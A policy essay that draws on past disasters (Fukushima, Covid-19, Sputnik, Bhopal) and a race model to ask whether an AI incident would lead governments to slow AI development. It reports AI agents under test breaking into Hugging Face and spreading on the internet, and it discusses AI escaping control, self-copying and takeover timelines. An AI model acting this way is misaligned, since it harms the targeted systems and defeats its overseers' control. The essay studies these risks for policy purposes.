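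Restraint also caused harm that its supporters hadn't planned for. Countries built few new reactors, so they kept old ones running past their intended retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that these were more likely to have accidents. Power stations also burned more coal and gas. The researchers estimate that the extra air pollution took 318 million years of life worldwide, though they warn against taking that figure literally.

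### One accident at Fukushima, several policies

Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors in the autumn of 2010. Within days of the Fukushima accident it suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors off the grid, and by the end of July it had a law to close them all. Merkel was mostly returning to an earlier plan, since a government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Voters could also respond quickly, because the state of Baden-Württemberg held an election two weeks after the accident. It gave the Greens their first state premier.

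In the month after the accident, WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries whether they favoured nuclear power and whether they had favoured it before. Worldwide, support fell from 57% to 49%. It fell eight points in Germany, from 34% to 26%, and about eight in France, where most people still supported nuclear power. People may have misremembered their earlier opinion, but that problem affects both countries.

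The Fukushima accident moved public opinion in the same direction in France and Germany, but only Germany decided to close its reactors. The size of the change in opinion can't explain this difference in policy. In Germany, most people already opposed nuclear power, a strong movement had campaigned against it for decades, and a plan was ready. California's wildfires also affected votes unevenly.

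After the 2011 Fukushima accident, support for nuclear power in Japan fell from 62% to 39%. The country shut down all its reactors for a time, created a new regulator, introduced stricter rules in July 2013, and then gradually restarted some reactors. Its government officially went back to supporting nuclear power in December 2022. Italians voted overwhelmingly in June 2011 against returning to nuclear power, which they had also rejected after Chernobyl. China stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half. The US regulator approved two new reactors in Georgia less than a year after the accident.

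If AI companies' home countries reacted this differently to an incident, most of the restraint might come from countries that develop little advanced AI. Germany could close its reactors without France's agreement, and doing so made it safer. But a country that stops training powerful models gets much less protection if others continue, because an AI system that escapes human control could cause harm anywhere.

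### Covid-19 and the missing prevention

The COVID-19 pandemic meets several of the conditions for a good warning shot better than any other case in the table. It was sudden, everyone noticed it, and scientists had warned about it for years. Governments responded with lockdowns, trillions of dollars in support and vaccines that were ready within a year, but nearly all of this dealt with the pandemic already under way.

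Governments have done less to prepare for the next pandemic. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, and most countries have had to follow the new version since September 2025. Countries also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them, according to Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

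Countries missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and are now aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines and treatments in return for samples, and that African governments in particular insist that neither part of this exchange come at the expense of the other. The pandemic created the demand for an agreement, but it also added to the mistrust between countries because rich countries got vaccines first.

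In October the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. By the declaration's estimate, the world underspends on pandemic preparedness by about $15 billion a year. Health campaigners welcomed the declaration but complained that it contained few measurable commitments, according to Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026).

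That sum is small compared with the harm. If spending the missing $15 billion every year prevented just one pandemic like Covid-19 per century, saving those 28 million lives would cost $1.5 trillion, or about $54,000 per life, even without counting the economic damage avoided. The US government routinely adopts safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each life they are expected to save. Governments could spend the money on mask stockpiles, sewage testing to spot new diseases, or cleaner air in public buildings, none of which would require the public to give up much.

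One reason they haven't is that the virus's origin is still disputed, so they have no agreed activity to restrict. There was also no single industry to regulate, and wars and other crises soon took up leaders' attention.

Another reason is that many people came to resent the response more than they feared the disease. Kaiser Health News found that by September 2021 at least 26 US states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health officials' powers. These laws, passed during the worst pandemic in a century, made it harder to fight the next one. An AI disaster could have a similar result if the emergency measures were clumsy, for example if a government shut down services that millions of people relied on.

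Covid-19 is therefore strong evidence that a big enough disaster does not always lead to prevention. It is weaker evidence about AI incidents in particular, because people have always lived with infectious disease and governments cannot stop viruses from evolving.

### What the faster responses had in common

A binding rule came within two years in six of the eight cases. These cases share several conditions, although none fully meets every one.

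People soon agreed that thalidomide had damaged the children and that the gas in Bhopal had come from the pesticide plant.

A proposal was also ready in each of these cases. Kefauver's bill, the test ban negotiations and Germany's earlier phase-out all predated the disasters, and before Bhopal some American states had laws that gave workers and residents a right to know about dangerous chemicals. Congress extended that idea to the whole country after Bhopal. It acted with more urgency because another leak in August 1985, at a West Virginia plant with the same owner, had sent more than a hundred people to hospital.

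Governments also knew whom to regulate. Drug makers, chemical plants and nuclear power companies were few enough to inspect, and most already had a regulator. The missile crisis involved only two governments, whose leaders had frightened each other.

Finally, most people gave nothing up, or at least didn't notice that they had. A hotline costs the public almost nothing. Germany's reactor closures were expensive, but much of the expense was hard to see. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that closing the first half cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced them.

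The Seveso disaster had a clear cause and a known company behind it, but the European directive that followed still took almost six years. Europe had no law on major industrial accidents to build on, and every member state had to agree to a new one. A treaty to restrain AI would face a similar problem, with more countries and higher stakes.

The response to the ozone hole, which is not in the table, shows how far restraint can go when people have to give up little. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987, without a deadly disaster to prompt them, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, so people kept their refrigerators and spray cans. More capable AI has no obvious comparable substitute, although advocates of narrow systems, built for one purpose such as designing drugs,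 hope that these could provide many of the benefits.

### The disasters that nobody cites

People remember Bhopal and Chernobyl partly because policy changes followed them. On November 19, 1984, two weeks before Bhopal, a gas storage site exploded in San Juanico, on the edge of Mexico City, and killed about 500 people. That explosion almost never appears in discussions of how disasters change policy. Lists of famous disasters leave out most cases like this, so they make disasters seem more likely to change policy than they are.

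This error can be large. Suppose 20 out of every 100 disasters lead to an important new law, and people remember 90% of those disasters and 10% of the others. They will then remember 18 disasters that led to a law and 8 that didn't, and conclude that about 70% of disasters lead to one, when the true figure is 20%.

The AI Impacts catalogue favors disasters that led to change, because it describes warning signs as events that activists used to build support and that led to lasting policies, though it includes a few with weak results, such as Covid-19. The eight cases in the table have the same bias. Their median delay of about 14 months is a poor guide to what an average disaster would produce, since most disasters never lead to such policies.

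The bias also affects explanations. With eight famous cases and four conditions, it is easy to find a pattern that fits. A fairer test is to look for disasters that met the conditions but did not lead to the expected reform. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The cause was clear, the gun industry was easy to identify, and senators had a bill to extend background checks on buyers. The bill would have burdened most people very little, and polls found that about 90% of Americans supported the idea. In April 2013 it failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

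The four conditions therefore aren't sufficient. Supporters of the bill greatly outnumbered its opponents, but the opponents were well organized, and many of them would vote on that issue alone. Kefauver had also faced a rich industry, which had weakened his bill until the shock of thalidomide made it dangerous for any politician to vote no. The outcome seems to depend on whether legislators fear the public more than they fear the industry, and polls of public support don't measure that.

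There is also a bias in the other direction, though probably a smaller one. Many accidents lead to modest changes in standards that few people outside the profession remember, so a count of famous laws misses them.

### How AI compares

AI does well on one of the conditions, because a handful of well-known companies develop the most capable models. These companies need large numbers of specialized chips, which are easier to track than the ingredients of most drugs. Open-weight models are harder to control after release, but training a leading one still takes a large organization.

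The existing proposals differ widely. The kill switch bill would let the US government stop a particular system, and Amodei has asked for mandatory testing. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence. If an incident opened a policy window tomorrow, legislators would probably choose something closer to the first two, because those are already bills or resemble rules for other industries. Kingdon's account suggests that supporters of a halt need to do much more work before the window opens, so that their proposal no longer seems strange to officials.

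Whether the cause would be clear depends on the incident. The July break-in met this condition, while an engineered pandemic probably wouldn't.

Voters might tolerate a slowdown in AI, even though more than a billion people use it, because limits on more capable models wouldn't take away the ones people already have. When drug rules tightened in 1962, Americans kept their existing drugs and couldn't miss the ones that companies never developed. Investors and governments would notice the losses from a slowdown much sooner, especially if they expected a rival country to press ahead, as Americans did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

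Organized opposition to AI regulation is also strong. Leading the Future, a political group with funding from AI investors and executives, raised more than $100 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. After Chernobyl, the fossil fuel industry had the money and the motive to campaign against nuclear power. No industry of that size would clearly profit if AI development slowed, although trade unions, publishers and people who live near data centres might apply some pressure.

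The 1962 drug law is probably the best model for people who want an AI incident to lead to restraint, because it shifted the burden of proof from the FDA to drug companies. New drugs had been approved automatically if the FDA didn't object in time, but the law required companies to convince the FDA first. The delay and expense held the industry back without a ban. The law also covered trials, since thousands of Americans had taken thalidomide while it was still being tested. A similar AI law would also have to cover companies' internal models, including those that nobody plans to sell, like most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

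## When alarm speeds a technology up instead of slowing it

Bhopal and Three Mile Island made people afraid of a technology they already had. A shock can also make people afraid that a rival has a technology they lack, which makes them want more of it. An AI incident could cause both fears at once, even within the same government.

### Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It weighed 184 pounds, carried a radio transmitter and harmed nobody. Both superpowers had promised to launch satellites during an international scientific year that began that July, but Americans had assumed theirs would be first. The rocket worried people most, because a rocket that could lift a satellite could presumably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

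Historians disagree about how much Sputnik frightened the public. Roger Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, describes hysteria and compares its effect on public opinion to Pearl Harbor's. But a 2024 history, *Eisenhower for Our Time*, cites a survey begun in the days after the launch, which found that 95% of Americans had heard of Sputnik, 40% had dismissed it without serious thought, and 80% believed their country was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that politicians and journalists created most of the crisis. Some were sincerely worried, while others saw that a Republican president had become vulnerable. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments*, Launius thinks the alarm peaked two months after the launch, when the Soviets had launched a dog and the first American attempt to launch a satellite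 had failed spectacularly.

If the survey is right, the government changed course without a mass panic. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States had a presidential science adviser, a new military research agency (ARPA), a civilian space agency (NASA) and a law that paid for science teaching and student loans. *Fellow Traveler*, an article on Sputnik's legacy, reports that funding for the National Science Foundation tripled right after the launch and by 1968 was twelve times its earlier level. By 1966 NASA was spending $5.9 billion a year, or 4.4% of the federal budget, according to the magazine *Distillations*.

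President Eisenhower thought much of the alarm was unjustified, and he had good evidence. American spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the photographs showed that it was at most a few months ahead in long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. A year before Sputnik, an American army rocket had flown high enough to launch a satellite, but the army had orders not to try. Eisenhower couldn't use the photographs to reassure the public without revealing the flights.

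A committee that Eisenhower had asked to study bomb shelters went beyond its task and called for an extra $3–5 billion a year in defence spending and for raising the planned initial number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. Its secret report leaked in December. Eisenhower eventually accepted a defence increase of about $2 billion that he considered unnecessary. Although he was a popular former general with better information than his critics, he could limit the buildup but not prevent it. A president who knew from secret intelligence that China was behind in AI might also find it hard to resist pressure to speed up.

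Sputnik also created a political opportunity that helped the education law pass. Eisenhower and his education secretary had already decided to promote mathematics and science teaching, because a bill to build more classrooms seemed unlikely to pass. A ready proposal helps people who want to speed up a technology as much as people who want to slow it down.

Sputnik is an imperfect comparison for an AI system escaping its operators, because Sputnik was a rival's success and an escape is a failure. A surprise breakthrough by a Chinese laboratory would be a closer match. But a failure can also show how powerful a technology is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed what similar models could do to an enemy's computers if someone could control them.

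### Gun laws after mass shootings

The same event can push the law in different directions depending on who holds power. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examines 25 years of US state gun laws. To account for national trends, it compares changes in states where a mass shooting had occurred with changes in other states over the same period.

A mass shooting led legislators in that state to introduce about 15% more gun bills the next year, or 2.4 more in an average state. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of gun deaths, but by an imprecise estimate, each of those deaths had roughly as much effect on new bills as 125 ordinary gun murders. This is some evidence that a shocking event gets legislators to act.

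In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws passed that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The researchers found no significant effect on laws in Democratic-controlled states, or on laws that tightened restrictions. For a legislator who believes armed citizens stop killers, a shooting is a reason to arm more citizens. After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state let teachers carry guns at school.

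Voters seem to have moved the other way. Yousaf (2021) found in *Sticking to One's Guns* that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. The two findings are compatible because a county is a small part of a state and gun-rights supporters were better organized. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control campaigners had become better prepared to promote specific policies when shootings made the news, so the pattern may have changed.

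The evidence that shootings lead to tighter gun laws is also weaker than the evidence that they lead to looser ones. The people who classified the laws disagreed so often that the researchers could use only 37% of the laws to measure whether rules were tightened or loosened. Shootings with ten or more deaths seemed to produce more restrictions under both parties, but that result is based on 11 cases.

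After an incident, legislators who think safety comes from limiting AI and those who think it comes from having the best AI could each propose more of what they already wanted. This division may be more relevant than the one between American parties, which aren't yet as divided over AI as they are over guns.

### AI as the remedy for AI

A hospital or power company that fears attacks by AI agents can't slow down AI development, but it can buy a better AI system to defend itself. If newer models find flaws that older ones miss, the buyer will want the newest. These purchases may each be sensible, but together they give AI companies more money to train the next model. Companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance after the July break-in, which is one example of alarm turning into demand for defensive tools.

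A pandemic created with AI could have the same effect. If AI helped to find the treatment and to screen orders for dangerous DNA, officials could reasonably conclude that they needed better biomedical AI quickly. Faster development would save lives, and governments could still show restraint by giving a powerful model to vetted defenders while delaying its general release. If attacks continued despite the new defences, the public might stop believing that more AI was the answer.

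Armed forces have even more reason to respond by buying AI. In the American Maven system, image-recognition models reportedly made targeting about ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. Suppose that in a military exercise, one drone running software written by an AI beats ten drones running the best earlier software. Generals will want that software, urgently so if an enemy demonstrated it first. The governments most likely to favour limits are those that know they are behind, but they can't restrain the countries that are ahead.

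An accident might make soldiers more careful than a demonstration would, because a weapon that attacks its own side is worse than having no weapon. But they could demand more reliable AI weapons without wanting less capable ones.

In the United States, fear of falling behind China was already an argument against restraint before the break-in. Six days before OpenAI's admission, Republican congressman Babin argued in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) for winning the race through "smart policy, not government control." *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties at a Senate hearing in June wanted to keep the American lead. They also thought the country could lose it without stronger safeguards around AI, according to *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (IANS, 2026). So rivalry can be an argument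 for rules too, although rules designed to protect a lead are unlikely to slow the leader much.

The break-in then became evidence for this existing argument. In *China has subverted the AI race*, Cain (2026) thinks most people missed the alarming part, that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the best American ones refused to help. On this reading, the incident is a reason to worry about American caution, even though an American company caused it.

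That worry was still prominent in November. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans called for low-cost American models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Both could have happened without the break-in, but they show what a proposal to slow American AI would have to overcome.

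The US government still interfered with its own companies despite fear of China. In June it suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model for almost three weeks. Cain also reports that on August 4 the White House called in four leading developers to review a voluntary framework that would give officials 30 days to test models before release. These measures affected who could use a model and when, but they didn't stop companies from training better ones.

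### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

The finance researcher David Tan has built a model of why competitors might keep racing even if they fully accept the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two countries are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. The one that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

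Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI if it is safe, and π is the chance that it is. S is the follower's share of that value. D is what a disaster would cost each country, and I is what the leader spends to deploy. The term for disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because the follower suffers as much as the leader. The advantage of going first is therefore:

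L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

A country that is certain its rival will deploy the technology can't avoid the disaster by waiting, so the size of the disaster gives it no reason to wait.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 60%, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. A warning shot then raises both countries' estimates of the harm a disaster would do to each of them from 100 to 200.

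| Outcome for one country | Before the warning (D = 100) | After the warning (D = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | 10 | −30 |
| Its rival deploys first | −40 | −80 |
| Advantage of going first | 50 | 50 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Before the warning, each country expected to gain by deploying. Afterwards, each expects to lose by deploying but does so anyway, because it would lose more if its rival deployed first. Tan calls the range of conditions where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as D rises.

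Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. It suffers the damage of a nuclear war only if someone attacks, so expecting worse damage gives it more reason to wait. That helps explain why the Cuban missile crisis could lead to a hotline and a test ban.

A warning can speed up the race. If a country believes its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, it also expects going first to reduce the chance of disaster. This adds D, the harm from a disaster, multiplied by the 10-percentage-point difference to the advantage of going first. The advantage is then 60 before the warning and 70 after it. After the warning, the country would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to keep its rival from deploying first. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each justified building AI partly by what less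 careful or less trustworthy rivals might do, though they can't all be right that they are the safest.

### Where the result breaks

The model assumes that a warning changes people's view of how bad a disaster would be. Most AI incidents would instead change their view of how likely one is, in which case π does not cancel. If the warning cut π from 60% to 30% for both countries, the advantage of going first would fall from 50 to 20, which isn't enough to stop the race. In this example π would have to fall below 10%, so a warning that changed only the odds would need to be extremely persuasive.

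The cancellation also fails if the danger depends on who builds the AI, in which case a warning can slow a country down or speed it up. Suppose a country puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 60%, perhaps because its own model has just caused an accident. The advantage of going first is then 40 − 0.1D, which is 30 before the warning and 20 after it. If D rose above 400, the country would rather let its rival go first. The effect of a warning therefore depends on whose system fails. An accident in China could make Americans more eager to race, while one in an American laboratory might make them doubt their own methods, unless they blamed only the company.

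In the model, more time for safety research makes AI safer, but the comparison between leader and follower assumes that both would deploy at the same moment. If the leader holds back, a rival that is behind will deploy later and may have learned more by then. If the rival's AI would have an 80% chance of being safe, the advantage of going first becomes 50 − 0.2D, which disappears once D reaches 250. But under the model's formula, raising the chance from 60% to 80% takes about 76% more research time. A rival only a few months behind would not gain that much time, and it might not spend the extra time on safety.

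The most influential assumption may be that the winner takes everything. If the follower could expect 30% of the gains, the advantage of going first would be only 14. Competing AI companies have so far stayed fairly close together, and several have made money at the same time. AGI might end that, especially if it quickly improved itself, but nobody knows.

Finally, the rival's deployment is certain in the model. If the two countries can make a binding agreement, the bottom row of the table becomes available, and the warning matters a great deal. Before the warning, a country would gain 10 by breaking the agreement. Afterwards it would lose 30, so each has a reason to keep its promise if it expects the other to. In a 2025 model for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the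 advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model applies to countries that haven't started racing, whereas his applies to countries that have.

The two models differ mainly in how much each country trusts the other. In the example, a country that waits after the warning loses 80 if its rival cheats, while a country that deploys immediately loses 30. Waiting is better if the country thinks the chance of cheating is below 37.5%. If D were 1,000, it could tolerate a chance of up to 87.5%. A more frightening warning therefore makes restraint worthwhile even between countries that distrust each other, provided there is a real chance that both will hold back.

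Inspections, such as monitoring the chips that companies use to train AI, could make cheating less likely. They would help most while both countries were far from AGI. Once AGI was close, the country that was behind could learn from inspections that it was about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes two other ways to change the payoffs. One is to make a developer post a large deposit, which it loses if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. Authorities would have to collect the money before any disaster, since nobody could collect it after human extinction. Only the leader bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel. In the equations, the leader pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, and the deposit must be twice D to make the leader count the harm to both countries. No company or government could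 post that much, but a smaller deposit would still reduce the advantage of going first. A government could demand a deposit from its own companies, but it would be much harder to make the United States or China pay one.

The other proposal is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the gains from AGI. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 42% of the gains to remove the advantage of going first, and about 47% to delay deployment until the expected benefits to both countries together outweighed the risks. But a country whose AGI gave it overwhelming power might not keep its promise to share. An agreement would be more believable if countries shared some of the technology or its profits before anyone had won.

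### Leaders who fear for their own lives

In *Warning shots a theory*, newsletter writer David Krueger thinks governments would be less passive about AI than comparisons with past disasters suggest, because a chemical leak or an unsafe drug didn't threaten politicians' own lives. He expects leaders who understand that AI threatens their lives to take it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

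This is a good reason to doubt that leaders will respond to AI as they did to Bhopal. But the race model still applies to leaders who fear for their own lives, because D already includes their deaths. A president who expects to die if either country builds AGI has a strong reason to seek an agreement but little reason to stop alone. Leaders who treat AI like a war could also respond as they did to Sputnik, with more money and secrecy, if they see China as the enemy and AI as the weapon.

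Krueger prefers to compare AI with nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed about the details. They then built tens of thousands of warheads. As Krueger says, their leaders understood the danger early, but that was not enough to prevent the buildup.

Growiec and Prettner argued in a 2025 paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, that people who expect extinction become more impatient and so invest less in preventing it. This effect seems more plausible for slow, expensive projects than for a decision to stop something that might kill them within a few years.

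AI executives offer a more troubling example. Altman and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies have kept building more capable models. They may not have believed the risk was high, or they may have thought that stopping would only let someone else take the lead. Altman can't order Anthropic to stop, but a president with the support of Congress could stop every American developer at once, and would then need to worry only about foreign ones.

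## Whether the response could come before it is too late

Even if a president and Congress agreed to stop every American AI developer, they would need time to do it, and AI systems would keep improving in the meantime. If the point of no return came before the restrictions took effect, they would be useless, however strict they were.

### The two clocks

Responding to an incident takes five steps. Someone has to notice it, investigators have to establish its cause, politicians have to agree on what to do, officials have to turn that agreement into binding rules, and regulators have to make companies obey them. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the first two steps took only weeks, but politicians had still not agreed on the kill switch bill at the end of November.

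The count also depends on which event it starts from. If it starts in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents on the internet, the first task took almost two months rather than nine days.

Enforcement can take as long as legislation. After governments amended the International Health Regulations, most countries had another 15 months before they had to comply. An order to stop training large AI models should be easier to enforce, because training needs big data centres that are hard to hide. But a government would still need inspectors who could tell whether a company had stopped.

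The five tasks can overlap, and a temporary measure can delay the point of no return while legislators work on a permanent law. Suppose the point of no return is 12 months of development away and a law takes 14 months, and so arrives two months late. If an emergency order halves the pace of development after two months, the remaining ten months of progress take twenty, and the point of no return moves to month 22. The law then arrives eight months early. The point of no return can also move closer. If AI systems double the pace of AI research, 12 months of progress takes only six.

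Nobody can tell how much time is left to respond, because the world could pass the point of no return well before any visible harm. The best available proxy is how fast AI systems are improving.

### How much AI improves during a delay

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At this rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two.

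Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows how that figure would change during three of the delays that followed past disasters if the trend continued, assuming a 40-hour working week.

| Past response | Delay | Growth in task length | 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| German law to close reactors after Fukushima | 5 months | 2.6 times | 71 hours, almost two working weeks |
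| US drug law after thalidomide | 11 months | 8.3 times | 224 hours, over five working weeks |
| US chemical safety law after Bhopal | 22 months | 69 times | About 1,870 hours, nearly a working year |

A law designed around the models in the incident would therefore first apply to much more capable ones. The trend can't reasonably be extended to much longer delays. Over the 71 months that Europe took to respond to the Seveso leak, 27 hours would grow to more than 11,000 working years.

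These figures measure ability on certain tasks, and a model with ten times the time horizon isn't ten times as dangerous. The danger might hardly change for a year and then jump because a model has learned one particular skill, such as copying itself faster than people can remove the copies. Defences may also improve along with the models.

The trend holds up fairly well under reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though at the current pace that error amounts to only about four months of progress. ErnestScribbler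 couldn't test a more serious possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time as well as the horizons.

Increasing the length of tasks AI can do by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a human two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. It was therefore much easier for developers to get AI from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Some of the earlier progress was less impressive than it looked, but the newest models are well past this easier range.

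### Whether the trend carries over to real work

There is more doubt about tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving even on these tasks. METR rated recent models as borderline acceptable at designing tests and those of a year earlier as clearly below standard. But one of METR's researchers expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

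Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes much further. Naam compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how well their models do the work that employees give them. Benchmark trends implied that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which implies a real figure of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

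Naam's comparison is a good reason not to equate a 27-hour benchmark result with 27 hours of ordinary work, but it's less clear that it should reassure anyone about the second clock. Employees may give models some impossible tasks, and Anthropic, which has published less of this data, may be ahead of both companies. Unreliable models can also do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Growth could also slow. Before 2024, time horizons grew about threefold a year. The research group Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check. Developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning, which at first used a small share of their computing power. They could increase that share very quickly while it was small, but not once it was large.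 If growth fell back to threefold a year, time horizons would grow about 7.5-fold during a delay as long as the one after Bhopal. That is slightly less than they would grow during the thalidomide delay at today's pace.

### Forecasts of a fast or slow takeoff

In a fast takeoff, the time left to act could run out before a legislative committee had finished its hearings, but most of the historical responses would have been quick enough for a slow one.

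The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, now think AI will probably reach a key milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. Until recently, even the most bullish of the forecasters gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

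They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, which ranges from a modest boost to something close to the start of a takeoff.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029. That would have left just enough time for a response that took about 14 months, as is typical of the famous cases, if the incident came near the start of the period.

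Paul Christiano, whose 2019 article seems to be the source of the term "warning shot", is even more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Of the eight disasters compared earlier, only four led to a signed rule within a year, and only two of those rules came within six months.

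Others expect more time. According to Mowshowitz, Dwarkesh Patel now predicts superintelligence by 2030. In February a METR researcher used a simple model to estimate that 99% of AI research would be automated by about 2032. With five years, countries could even negotiate a treaty if they started promptly. But the researcher's model is older than the evidence that changed Lifland and colleagues' minds, so it deserves less weight than Naam's data as a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

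Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because much of the best evidence is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, and it acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. But a legislator trying to learn whether a takeoff has begun must rely on a summary, which slows the first task on the first clock.

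### How the government stopped two models in June

Governments can sometimes act within days. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models, days after the company unveiled them. Anthropic immediately withdrew both models for everyone.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company said it could only be sure of complying by switching the models off for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

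No disaster prompted the order. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) gives Anthropic's account that security researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Without those safeguards, the model could find and potentially exploit software flaws. Officials were already nervous because Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that Mythos was very good at finding such flaws.

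The case is therefore strong evidence that governments can act on AI before something terrible happens, since officials acted on a technical report about a possible misuse. But it provides little evidence about whether incidents mobilize the public, because officials acted before most people could have heard of the problem.

The restraint was short. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 was still restricted to US organizations that the government had approved. OpenAI also agreed, at the administration's request, to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved customers for a time.

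The government's restrictions applied to OpenAI's customers and did not stop OpenAI from testing its own model. About two weeks after OpenAI announced the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of that model were among the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests.

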